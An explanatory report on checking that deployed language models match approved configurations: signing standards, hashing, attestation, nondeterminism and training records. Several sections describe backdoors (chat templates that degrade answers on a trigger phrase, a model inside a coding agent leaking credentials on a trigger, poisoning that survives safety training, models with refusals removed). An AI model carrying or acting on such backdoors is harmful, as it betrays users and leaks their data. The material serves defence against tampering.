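# Verifying the configuration of deployed AI models along a supply chain

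## What a model's configuration includes and what verifying it means

A large language model is a program that takes in text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers used to calculate those probabilities. Most organisations that use a model did not train it. Typically, one company trains a base model, another trains it further for a narrower job, someone else compresses it to run on cheaper hardware, and a hosting company runs it for customers. Verifying the configuration of a deployed model means checking that the system answering requests at the end of this chain is the one somebody approved, and that nobody swapped or altered anything along the way.

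A deployed AI system has many parts that someone could swap. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, found that 48 open-source projects that companies use to build and run AI systems depend on 11,508 packages, totaling roughly 392 million lines of code. The models also pass through third parties, because large developers mostly publish full-size weights and leave volunteers to make the compressed files that people download. In April 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, the dominant format for compressed models, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026).

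Take an invented case. Developer A releases a base model. B, a fine-tuner (a developer who trains a base model further and ships the result), teaches it to summarise medical notes. C compresses B's version, D hosts it, hospital E sends notes to it, and auditor F inspects the arrangement for E. They can inspect very different things:

| Party | Weights and other files | Logs | Machines that run the model | Replies |
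|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, base developer | Its own | Its own training run | No | No |
| B, fine-tuner | A's release and its own | Its own training run | No | No |
| C, compressor | B's release and its own | Its own conversion | No | No |
| D, host | C's release | Its own servers | Yes | Yes |
| E, hospital | No | No | No | Yes |
| F, auditor | Whatever A to D hand over | Whatever A to D hand over | Only if D agrees | Yes, through test requests |

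E acts on the summaries and sees the least. Customers of commercial models are in the same position. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. Its customers had no changelog and no older version to return to. They could tell from the replies alone that something had changed, but not what it was.

### The parts of a configuration

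Configuration here means everything that determines how a deployed model behaves: weights, adapters, tokenizer, chat template, number format, system prompt, sampling settings, filters, tool permissions and serving software. Changing just one of these can alter the model's replies.

The weights are the most obvious part of a configuration. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) briefly trained small models further, for 200 steps by default, to make their output steadier. The output became somewhat steadier, but accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell by between 1.3 and 2.9 points. B may prefer to ship an adapter, a small set of added weights that works only with the base model B trained it on. If A then publishes a slightly newer base and D loads B's adapter onto it, the result is what Cesarano and Monperrus call undefined behaviour, even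 though every file is genuine. They found no dependency tool that enforces the pairing.

The tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model processes it, using an ordered list of rules for joining characters into longer pieces. Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Train It and Forget It*, shuffled that list for one seven-billion-parameter model without changing the weights. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 0.656 to 0.617. On open-ended writing, a measure of how closely the output resembles human text fell from 0.904 to 0.245. An auditor who tested B's summariser only with multiple-choice questions would probably dismiss the difference, even though the damage shows in longer text such as summaries.

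A chat template is a small program that wraps each conversation in the markers a model learned in training. It looks like formatting, and few people read it. Fogel and colleagues altered only the template in eighteen models. When an input contained a chosen trigger phrase, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. They measured no loss on all other inputs, and the altered files passed Hugging Face's automated security scans. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post from the project behind the widely used serving program vLLM, describes an accidental mismatch between vLLM and the template of the model Kimi K2. vLLM could parse only 218 of more than 1,200 potential tool calls (requests by the model to use outside software).

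Number format is the precision with which a machine stores each weight and intermediate result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which a 32-bit format stores almost exactly but the two common 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, round to 1.0. C quantises the model, which means storing its weights in fewer bits. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a quantised model usually keeps the original's name although its numerical behaviour differs and it performs measurably worse on tasks that need exact numerical reasoning. Getting drug doses right in a medical note may well be such a task.

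D also chooses how to draw a token from the probabilities. Yuan and colleagues report a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. When the sampling setting called temperature is 0, the software always picks the likeliest token, which here is "know". At temperature 1, with no other cut-off, it picks "have" about 44% of the time. For this reason, Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduces a tool for checking whether other companies run the Kimi models accurately, lists the temperature and length limit beside each reference score.

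The system prompt is the instruction that precedes every request. If D deletes a line asking for every drug and its dose, E gets less detailed summaries even though the model's weights are the same. Filters block or rewrite the model's inputs and outputs. If D added a rule against drug names for another customer, it would also remove prescriptions from E's summaries. Tool permissions determine which outside systems the model can read or change. With read access to the pharmacy record, the same model can fill in a missing dose, and with write access it can also enter a wrong prescription.

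The remaining part of the configuration is the serving software, which runs the model's calculations and returns its replies. In August 2025, an optimisation in Anthropic's serving code occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a few people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer. The fault did not appear on other companies' platforms, and Anthropic fixed it by rolling back the change.

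### Four claims behind "the approved model"

When D tells E that it runs the approved model, D could mean several things, and evidence for one often provides no support for another.

D may mean that its file contains the same bytes that C released. This claim is the easiest to check, but it is also easy to overrate. Suppose an attacker breaks into B's training cluster and plants a hidden behaviour in the model. If B unknowingly releases that model, every later check will still confirm that D holds B's genuine file. Cesarano and Monperrus use a similar case to argue that a hash of the weights authenticates the file but reveals nothing about the process that produced it.

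A claim about origin goes further and states that B made this model from A's base, with this data, by these steps. In ordinary software, a sceptic can check such a claim by rebuilding the program from its source and comparing the bytes. Training does not allow this, since two runs of the same procedure on the same machines end with different weights. E must instead rely on a provenance record, a signed statement of the inputs and steps, and trust whoever signed it. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using re-derivation (repeating a step from its declared inputs and comparing the result byte for byte) for steps that repeat exactly, such as file conversion and quantisation, so that E has to trust the signer only about the training itself.

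E cannot determine from the file or its origin what D's servers are currently running. D could keep the approved file on disk and load a cheaper one. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers on verifying AI systems, singles out verification of the running model as commercially useful and within reach of current methods. It also says an auditor would care because outside evaluators' results no longer apply if the running model is a modified version of the one they tested.

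E ultimately wants a model that behaves acceptably, and checking the configuration cannot ensure that. If the approved model invents doses, a flawless check confirms only that E is receiving that model. Configuration checks cover the file, its origin and the running system, while assessing the model's behavior requires testing. Each test result applies only to the configuration tested, so F's findings from March are useful in June only if somebody can show that D still runs what F tested.

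### Digests, signatures, logs and commitments

Nearly every method of checking a configuration starts with a hash function, which turns a file into a short value called a digest. The common function SHA-256 produces 64 hexadecimal characters whether the input is a sentence or 100 gigabytes of weights. Changing a single byte of the input produces an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same digest.

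Suppose C releases a model as three files: the weights, the tokenizer and the chat template. C hashes each file, then joins the digests of the weights and the tokenizer and hashes the result. C joins that hash to the template's digest and hashes again to get the root of a Merkle tree. Someone who redistributes the model between C and D then edits one line of the chat template. The digests in the table are invented and cut to four characters.

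| Item | As C released it | As D received it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Tokenizer | 90ab | 90ab |
| Chat template | d45f | 1b82 |
| Weights and tokenizer together | 3e07 | 3e07 |
| Root | a6c9 | 58f4 |

If D compares only the weights, it finds that they match and installs the altered template. If it compares the roots instead, it detects the change and can work down the tree to locate it. The tree also lets F confirm that a template belongs to the release without downloading the weights. F needs only the template, the value 3e07 and the true root. For a release cut into a million pieces, F would need about 20 values like 3e07 to check one piece.

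A digest on a web page is no help if the attacker can edit the page. So C signs the root: it uses a private key to compute a signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. E or F must still learn that the public key is C's, and a certificate answers that question, being a statement by some authority, itself signed, that this key belongs to this company. The regress stops at a key that the checker has stored in advance and decided to trust. (The Open Source Security Foundation has a standard for signing model releases along these lines.)

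A thief who steals C's key can sign anything, and C could sign two versions and give one to D and the other to F. A transparency log reduces both risks. It is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot alter or remove one unnoticed, because the entries form a Merkle tree and the operator regularly publishes the tree's signed root. Anyone can ask for proof that an entry is in the tree, or that today's tree extends yesterday's. D and F can also compare roots to check whether the operator has shown them different lists. The log does not prevent a bad signature, but it leaves a record that someone checking the log can find.

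B can bind itself to its weights while keeping them private by publishing a commitment, which is a digest computed from the weights and a random number. B can later reveal the weights and the number to F, who recomputes the digest and checks that it matches. B cannot substitute other weights that give the same digest. The random number hardly matters for weights, since nobody could guess billions of values, but it stops a competitor from identifying D's system prompt by hashing a few thousand likely prompts and looking for a match.

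### The roles in remote attestation

All of these tools deal with data that somebody already holds. To learn what is in the memory of D's servers, E needs evidence from the servers themselves. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides a vocabulary and an architecture for this. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. It describes remote attestation, in which one machine produces evidence about its own state so that a distant party can decide whether to deal with it. E is in the same position as the healthcare system in one of the paper's opening examples, which refuses to send patient records to a machine that is not known to be in a good state.

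The attester, which produces the evidence, is here a protected part of D's server that measures the rest of the server. Birkholz and colleagues describe a cascade in which code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, and that program measures the operating system's core. Each stage finishes measuring the next before the next one starts. One could extend the cascade to the serving software and the model files.

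F fits the role of verifier, which appraises the evidence. F compares the measurements with reference values, which are the approved digests and have to come from a supplier. C supplies them for the weights, tokenizer and template, drawing on what A and B released. For the serving software, they come from whoever wrote and approved it. E is the relying party, which uses the verifier's result to decide whether to send the notes. The endorser vouches that the attester's hardware measures and signs correctly. None of A to F can do that. The processor's manufacturer does it, so E's assurance depends on a seventh company with which it may have no dealings.

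Who holds each role depends on the question being asked. If B wants to keep D from seeing its weights, B can encrypt them and release the key only to a machine that passes attestation. B is then the relying party, and E has no part in the exchange. The architecture also lets one organisation hold several roles, so D could serve as verifier of its own machines, but E would then have little more than D's own assurance to rely on.

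D's evidence can reach F in two ways. In the passport model, D sends the evidence to F, receives a result and shows that result to E. In the background-check model, D sends the evidence to E, which forwards it to F. The passport model requires E to check that the result is recent. If D obtains a result on Monday and changes the model on Tuesday, Monday's result still looks valid unless it has a time limit.

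### Why one model gives different replies

F can't reliably skip all this by sending D's service a request, running the same request on its own copy of the model and simply comparing the answers. At any temperature above 0, tokens are chosen partly at random, so the answers can differ even if both copies of the model are identical. Setting the temperature to 0 should fix this, but in practice the answers often still differ.

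Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports sending a large model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The replies came in 80 distinct versions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The cause is rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1000, 4 and 4 from left to right, it gets 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1008, which rounds to 1010. Real machines keep more digits but add thousands of terms, so a different order changes the last digits of the result. Usually this doesn't affect the text. But in the example from Yuan and colleagues, where "know" led "have" by almost six percentage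 points, another run of the same model put "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. This changed the most likely token, which could change all the text after it.

Researchers disagree about why the order varies. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines disputes this because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gave identical bits every time. It attributes the variation to batching. A host processes many customers' requests together, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so E's summary depends on how busy D is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which covers another widely used serving program, also identifies batch size as the largest source of variation.

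The control runs of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also support batching as the explanation. When they ran each text alone twice, the chosen tokens never changed. When they ran the texts in batches of 32, a small model's top choice of token changed at 320 of 32,640 steps in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in the 32-bit format, FP32.

If this is right, it is fairly good news for F, because D can record batch sizes or remove their effect. Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The rewritten routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a separate job with a smaller model. The other option is FP32, which needs roughly twice the memory and computation.

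Matching outputs is harder across different machines. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists GPU architecture and the block sizes inside individual routines among the causes of differing output, and D and F may well differ on both. Yuan and colleagues ran the same models at temperature 0 on twelve set-ups, varying the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. The accuracy of one seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on the AIME'24 maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups in BF16 and zero in FP32. The BF16 figure is higher than usual because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. Even so, a difference between F's summary and D's does not by itself show that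 D swapped the model, and a host that did swap it could blame rounding.

F can also make the tolerance too strict. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that one model's results did not vary with batch size when the texts were 512 tokens long, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the results at more than half the steps. An auditor who calibrated on the longer texts would set the tolerance to zero and then accuse an honest host. F therefore has to measure normal variation using the same text lengths, batch sizes and kind of hardware as D.

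## Signing a released model: the OpenSSF standard and NVIDIA's catalogue

A signs its base model so that B can check who released the files and whether anyone has changed them since. Companies have long signed ordinary programs for the same reason, but models are harder to sign because one release can contain many files and run to hundreds of gigabytes. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group for open-source software security, introduced a format for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) describes a single signature that can cover the weights, configuration files, tokenizer and datasets.

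### How A signs and B checks

A's signing program computes a digest of every file and lists the file names and digests in a manifest, which A then signs. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guidance paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises against signing each file separately. If every file had its own signature, D could combine the weights of one version with the tokenizer of another and every check would still pass. With a manifest, a computer can still hash the files in parallel, and D can skip files that it won't load, for example when a release contains the same weights in two formats.

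The OMS manifest is an in-toto statement, which ties a list of files and their digests to a claim about them. In-toto is a framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. The signing program wraps the statement and its signature in a standard envelope, then adds the certificate or public key needed to check the signature. The publisher releases the result as a separate file beside the model. Signing doesn't change the model files, so the method works for any file format.

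A can sign with a private key, but it then has to protect that key from theft for years. Sigstore, a set of signing tools and services under OpenSSF, avoids this. One of A's engineers logs in through an account she already has. The account provider confirms her identity to Sigstore, which issues a short-lived certificate tying a new key to that identity. The program signs the manifest, and A never needs the key again, though someone who hijacks the engineer's account can still sign as A. Google, which helped launch the first stable version of the signing library in April 2025, recommends Sigstore as the default, arguing that the average developer doesn't want to manage keys and replace them after a theft.

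Sigstore also records the signature in a public transparency log. If different users are shown different versions of a model, the log exposes this only to someone who checks it, so Google's claim that the log makes this impossible is slightly too strong. A should also check the log, because an entry that A didn't make means someone else has signed in its name. OMS also lets companies sign with their own keys and certificates, but they must then arrange any public record themselves.

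To check the release, B tells the verification program whose signature to expect and which account provider should vouch for that person. The program checks the signature, recomputes the digest of each file on B's disk and compares it with the manifest. The check fails if any digest doesn't match. B has to specify the right identity, because an attacker can alter A's weights and sign them through his own account, which produces a valid signature from the wrong signer.

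CoSAI recommends checking a model right after the download and, ideally, again just before the software loads it from disk, since somebody could change the files in between. Checking early also matters because pickle, a format long used for model files, can run hidden code as soon as a program opens the file.

### What the manifest misses

A can only sign files that exist when it makes the release. D and E settle much of the configuration afterwards.

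| Part of the configuration | Does A's manifest cover it? |
|---|---|
| Weights, tokenizer, chat template | Yes, if A ships them as files |
| Adapter | No, B signs it in a release of its own |
| Number format | Only the format of the stored weights; D can calculate in another |
| Sampling settings | At most A's suggested defaults, which D can override |
| System prompt, filters, tool permissions | Usually not, because D or E sets them later |
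| Serving software | No, D installs it separately |

D could therefore pass every OMS check and still run the summariser with a system prompt that leaves out the doses.

A signature check can also miss added files. An attacker could put a second chat template in the model's folder without changing any signed file. If D's checker looks only at the files in the manifest, they will all match, and if the serving software gives the new template priority over the old one, it will use the attacker's. Fogel and colleagues' experiments showed how much damage a template can do by itself. CoSAI says that model hubs, the sites that store and distribute models, could reject uploads containing files that the manifest doesn't list. D would be wise to apply the same rule.

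### Signing in NVIDIA's catalogue

The best-documented use of OMS is in NGC, the online catalogue from which the chip maker NVIDIA distributes models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes there since March 2025, and NGC was the first major hub to do this. NVIDIA signs each version just before publication and puts a "Signed" badge on the model's page.

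To verify a model, a customer installs the open-source verification tool, downloads the model and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's public certificate, and runs the tool on all three. The tool reports whether verification succeeded. NVIDIA also recommends checking the digest of the tool itself. A fake tool with a similar name could report success for any model.

The third step needs care because the certificate comes from the catalogue's own server. An attacker who controlled the catalogue might replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. Verification would then still succeed for a first-time customer, but it would fail for a customer who had saved the original certificate earlier or obtained it some other way.

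Customers can also easily mistake NVIDIA's signature for the model developer's. NVIDIA illustrates the badge with Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. A successful check shows that the customer has the files NVIDIA published. To know that those files match Meta's release, the customer needs either Meta's own signature or NVIDIA's assurance.

Signing only just before publication leaves another gap, CoSAI points out, because a malicious insider could alter the model after training ends and the company would then sign the altered files. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites an actual case of insider sabotage, by a ByteDance intern against the company's internal models. CoSAI suggests signing once at the end of training and again at publication, so that a checker can compare the two.

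Buyers in late 2026 can't assume that a model comes with a signature. In September 2025 CoSAI wrote that industry partners had adopted OMS, but its only case study was NVIDIA. Google said in 2025 that it planned to build signing into the upload process of model hubs. Joint guidance that Microsoft and NVIDIA issued in 2026 still covers unsigned models, and it advises companies to record the integrity of such a model as an open risk, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Without a rule for unsigned models, signing gives little protection, because an attacker who can't forge a signature can delete it.

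### Why B has to sign again

Before B trains anything, it verifies A's release. Google lists the start of further training as one of the points at which to check a model. Without this check, B could spend its whole training budget on a tampered base and then sign the result. B then trains the model on medical notes, edits the chat template and keeps the tokenizer. These digests are again invented.

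| Item | A's release | B's release |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 5e83 | c207 |
| Tokenizer | 90ab | 90ab |
| Chat template | 2f60 | d45f |
| Root | 1d94 | b36f |
| Signer | A | B |

If B shipped its new files with A's signature, the check would fail, because A's manifest lists 5e83 as the digest of the weights. B can't correct the manifest either, because A's signature is valid only for the old manifest and only A can produce one for a new manifest. The check should fail, since A has never seen B's medical data and has no reason to vouch for B's summaries.

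So B signs its own manifest. For F to trace the model back to A, B's signed statement must also cite the root of A's release, 1d94, and the identity whose signature B checked. F can then verify B's signature, use the root to look up A's manifest, and verify A's signature on it. F doesn't need to download A's weights, because A's manifest contains all the digests. CoSAI calls this signature chaining and treats it as the second stage of maturity, after signing single releases. At the third stage, signed records also describe how a company made the model, and software checks them against the buyer's rules.

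B may have to put the citation in a separate signed statement. When OpenSSF introduced OMS, Maruseac and colleagues described an optional section for extra fields but said support for it was still to come. CoSAI also expected later versions of the library to include signed provenance records.

F also has only B's claim as evidence of the link. No calculation connects c207 to 5e83, so B could have started from some other model and cited A's. Signed records of the training steps would give F more evidence. As a partial check, Gan and Ghodsi suggest signing a digest of each layer as well as one of the whole model. Some fine-tuners change only a few layers and freeze the rest. If B did this and A had signed its layers separately, F could confirm that the frozen layers came from A. F would see only that the layers B trained had changed.

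An adapter makes this easier. D loads A's original weights, which A's signature still covers, and adds B's adapter, which B has signed with a citation of 1d94. D's software can then refuse to load the adapter onto any other base. Cesarano and Monperrus found no dependency tool that enforces this pairing, but a signed citation would at least give such a tool a stated pairing to enforce.

Compression changes the weights, so C has the same task as B. It must verify B's release, sign the compressed files itself and cite b36f. Otherwise, anyone who downloads a compressed copy has no signed link back to B.

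### Leaving trust to the buyer

The chain now has signatures from A, B and C, and CoSAI lets buyers decide how much to trust each one. Under its approach, which it calls the claimant model, a producer signs claims about an AI model. These can include the model's digest, how the producer made it, or a property such as a test score. Buyers first decide whether they trust the signer's identity, then check the signature and accept the claim. If the claim later proves false, they trust that signer less.

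Under this arrangement, no central body has to certify models, so buyers can react quickly. If someone hijacks B's account, D can remove B from its list of accepted signers the same day. D's policy can also include rules unrelated to signatures, such as a ban on pickle files.

The approach works best for claims that somebody can test. If B inflates a score, F can rerun the test and catch it, but a hidden backdoor that nobody triggers won't damage B's reputation. E also never holds the files, so it relies on D to run the check and report the result. E's contract can require D to load only models signed by C, with links back to B and A.

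CoSAI goes too far when it says that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence or liability. If B's model outputs made-up doses, B's signature proves that B released the model, which would presumably help whoever sues B. The signature would protect B, though, if a later company had altered the model.

### The cost of hashing large models

D should verify the model every time it loads it, but hashing takes time. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate that an ordinary processor needs several minutes to compute the SHA-256 digest of a 100-gigabyte model, and tens of minutes for a model of nearly a terabyte. Their estimates are rough and don't fully agree, since they also give 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models averaging 50 gigabytes, or only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. Even a minute's delay matters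 to a host that starts extra servers whenever demand rises.

Spoczynski and Melara warn that if D checks the model only once, the stored result becomes wrong when someone later changes the weights. They add that the main processor ordinarily checks the model before sending it to the GPU, so an attacker with access to the connection or to the GPU's memory can alter the weights after the check.

Both problems would shrink if the GPU did the hashing. Gan and Ghodsi's system, *Sentry*, checks the weights once they are in GPU memory. SHA-256 normally processes a file from start to end, which makes little use of a GPU's ability to run thousands of operations at once. Sentry instead cuts the weights into 8,192-byte blocks, hashes many blocks in parallel and combines their digests in a Merkle tree.

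Gan and Ghodsi report that this tree method hashed models up to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor when using SHA-3, which is slow on ordinary processors. With SHA-256, for which modern processors have special instructions, the gain ranged from 1.1 to 30 times on their main test GPU and reached 52 times for the largest model on an A100, a GPU built for data centres. The SHA-256 figures matter more for OMS, whose published examples use that function. Lattice hashing, which adds the digests together instead of hashing them in pairs, gave gains of up to 500 times, but Sigstore doesn't support it.

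The largest model tested took up 8.6 gigabytes. Copying its layers into one continuous stretch of memory before hashing needed another 8.6 gigabytes, while hashing them in place needed only 54 megabytes. Signing took about 9 milliseconds for a single digest and 38 milliseconds for a model with a digest for each of its 932 layers. These overheads are small, but the largest model had only 1.6 billion parameters, far fewer than models that take minutes to hash have. Sentry also runs only on NVIDIA's GPUs.

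D couldn't use Sentry to check an existing OMS signature, because a digest built from a tree of blocks differs from the ordinary digest of the same file. C would have to sign the tree's root as well. Sentry's check of a model covers only the weights, so D would still have to hash the tokenizer and chat template in the usual way, but both are small.

Spoczynski and Melara designed a similar system, optimised for Intel's GPUs. They say it cuts the time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. That seems plausible, since the connection they describe carries 32 gigabytes per second and could deliver the whole model in just over three seconds. Gan and Ghodsi's timings are easier to judge because they are broken down by model, hash function and GPU. A faster check doesn't help E if D lies about the result. To address that, Spoczynski and Melara want the hardware to attest that the check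 took place, but their design depends on Intel technology that was not yet available.

### Signed backdoors

A signature protects whatever is in the file, including a backdoor. In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery showed how little work a backdoor takes. The company's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes a seven-billion-parameter model that, while running inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, sent out a project's credentials when a trigger phrase appeared. Help Net Security reports that the researchers started from an open model by Alibaba and used a public dataset and a rented GPU.

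A signature would have helped if the victim wanted Alibaba's original and checked for Alibaba's signature, because the altered copy would have failed the check. But many people want an altered copy. ProjectDiscovery says that fine-tunes, merged adapters and "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the ability to refuse requests, can all carry backdoors. Alibaba's signature can't cover any of these. The person who altered the model can sign it with the backdoor in place, and every check will pass. E is in this position too, because it wants B's summariser and has to trust B.

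Help Net Security reports that guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior" and to use signatures to confirm that the file they received is the one its developer published. According to the guidance, no number of behavioral tests can show which model a company has received. Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while leaving its performance on ordinary tasks intact, so good test scores don't rule out tampering.

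Backdoors strengthen this argument. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a poisoned model behaves normally under almost all conditions, and that Anthropic failed to remove the hidden behaviour from such models with a range of safety training methods. F could run thousands of medical notes through the summariser and never hit the trigger. But a digest catches even a tiny change made after release. Help Net Security describes an attack by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe that planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. D would catch it by comparing the altered file with the original's signed manifest, without knowing the trigger.

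The guidance is right about the order, but it doesn't remove the objection. Even after D has confirmed that the file is C's, and F has followed the links to B and A, E still depends on A, B and C being honest and having kept intruders out of their training systems. Google likewise says that signatures let users trust a model only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. E should therefore limit what a bad model could do. The guidance recommends access restrictions, filtering and human oversight. For example, blocking a summariser from contacting outside systems stops it from sending them patient records, whatever its weights contain.

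Signatures become useful again if somebody finds the backdoor. Suppose a researcher discovers in June that B's March release leaks records. B's signed manifest lists the digests of that release, and C's citation of b36f shows that C built its compressed version from it. D can search its servers for C's files within minutes, and E can tell which of its summaries came from those files if D kept a record of what it loaded and when.

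## Recording what was fine-tuned: AIBoMGen and the Composer 2 disclosure

B's signed release cites A's, but F must trust B's claim that it started from A's model. B could also omit the citation. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI coding editor, released a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

### How the base model of Composer 2 became known

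In its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), Cursor attributed the model's improvement to its "first continued pretraining run", followed by reinforcement learning (training by reward) on long coding tasks. Continued pretraining means training an existing model on more text, so a careful reader could tell that Composer 2 had a base model, but Cursor did not indicate in the post whose it was.

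According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer who posts as Fynn discovered Composer 2's base model within hours. Fynn sent the editor's traffic through a program on a local machine and saw a model name ending in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in an outgoing request. Cursor soon blocked this kind of inspection. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees with the discovery. A weaker source, the BestHub blog post *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, reports that Moonshot's staff compared the two models' tokenizers and found them identical. Fynn and the employees could each have made the discovery.

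Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, confirmed within hours that Composer 2 was built on a Kimi model. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss" and promised to do better with the next model. In a statement on 20 March, reproduced in Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

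Cursor's research team then named the base model, Kimi K2.5, in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), also dated March. The team had chosen the 1.04-trillion-parameter model after testing candidates on coding knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code. Rush repeated the disclosure on the company's website in *A technical report on Composer 2*. In early April, Cursor still had not named the base model in the launch post, though it mentioned the technical report there.

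A customer could check very little of this. The name in the traffic was an unsigned label that Cursor could have changed at any time. The public statements are better evidence, because Cursor, Moonshot and Fireworks AI all agree and Cursor had reasons to keep quiet. For other details, Cursor is the only source. Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base, and no customer can test that. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reported in May that Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi checkpoint (a saved set of weights). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data for that version under "Undisclosed".

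The base model matters to a customer who has rules about suppliers, or who needs to know whether a flaw in Kimi K2.5 also affects Composer 2. In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that Cursor itself planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). The launch post would not have helped a customer who had the same concern in March.

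### What a bill of materials can prove

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as the base model, datasets, software and training settings. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. The two main formats for these lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI. If Cursor had published a list that named the base model, a customer's software could have found Kimi K2.5 in it.

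Such lists also help when somebody discovers a problem in a shared component. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified over 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where possible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could automate the withdrawals, because no software linked the dataset to the models trained on it.

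But a list that a developer fills in by hand can be wrong. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *AIBoMGen* to a format proposed by the company Manifest Cyber. The format's example has no digests or signatures. Generating the list afterwards doesn't solve the problem. ALOHA, a tool that compiles bills of materials for models on Hugging Face from the information published with them, repeats whatever the uploader got wrong or left out. If B signs its list, F knows who is responsible for a false entry but still can't tell which entries are false.

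### How AIBoMGen records a training run

AIBoMGen, an open-source platform from Vandendriessche and colleagues, runs the training job itself and records what the job used, instead of relying on the developer to do so.

B would upload a base model, a dataset and the training settings. The platform queues the job, and a worker machine downloads the files and trains the model in a container, which isolates the job from the rest of the machine. The worker also records the software environment. When training ends, it computes a SHA-256 digest of every input and output, lists the digests in an in-toto record and signs it. It then writes a bill of materials in CycloneDX format, links it to the in-toto record and signs it too. The platform doesn't let B run its own code on the worker, because that code could falsify the record or bypass it.

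Suppose B had trained its summariser this way. The digests and settings are invented, and the digests of A's and B's weights match those in their signed releases.

| Item in the record | Value |
|---|---|
| Base weights that B uploaded | 5e83 |
| Medical notes | 61fa |
| Training settings | 3 passes over the data, batch size 32 |
| Container image | e8d0 |
| Weights after training | c207 |

F can find the digest 5e83 in A's signed manifest and c207 in B's, and a third party now vouches that the fine-tuning started with A's weights and ended with B's. If B had secretly started from another model, the first row would contain a different digest.

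B couldn't use AIBoMGen for this yet. The platform handles only classification and regression (predicting a number) on tables and images, using the TensorFlow library. Its developers would have to vet and add any other kind of training. They describe it as a proof of concept and advise against using it in production.

AICert, an earlier system by Mithril Security, comes closer to what B needs. It supports fine-tuning inside a fixed container and uses a security chip to tie the settings, data and resulting weights to measurements of the machine's startup. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that it gives only a coarse view of what happens during the run.

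### Tests, overhead and the signing key

AIBoMGen took about 0.4 seconds to make a record, however long the training lasted. This added 3% to the average training time of 13.1 seconds with five passes over the data, and less than 0.2% to the 230.8 seconds that training took with 100 passes. The bill of materials also needed little storage compared with the model.

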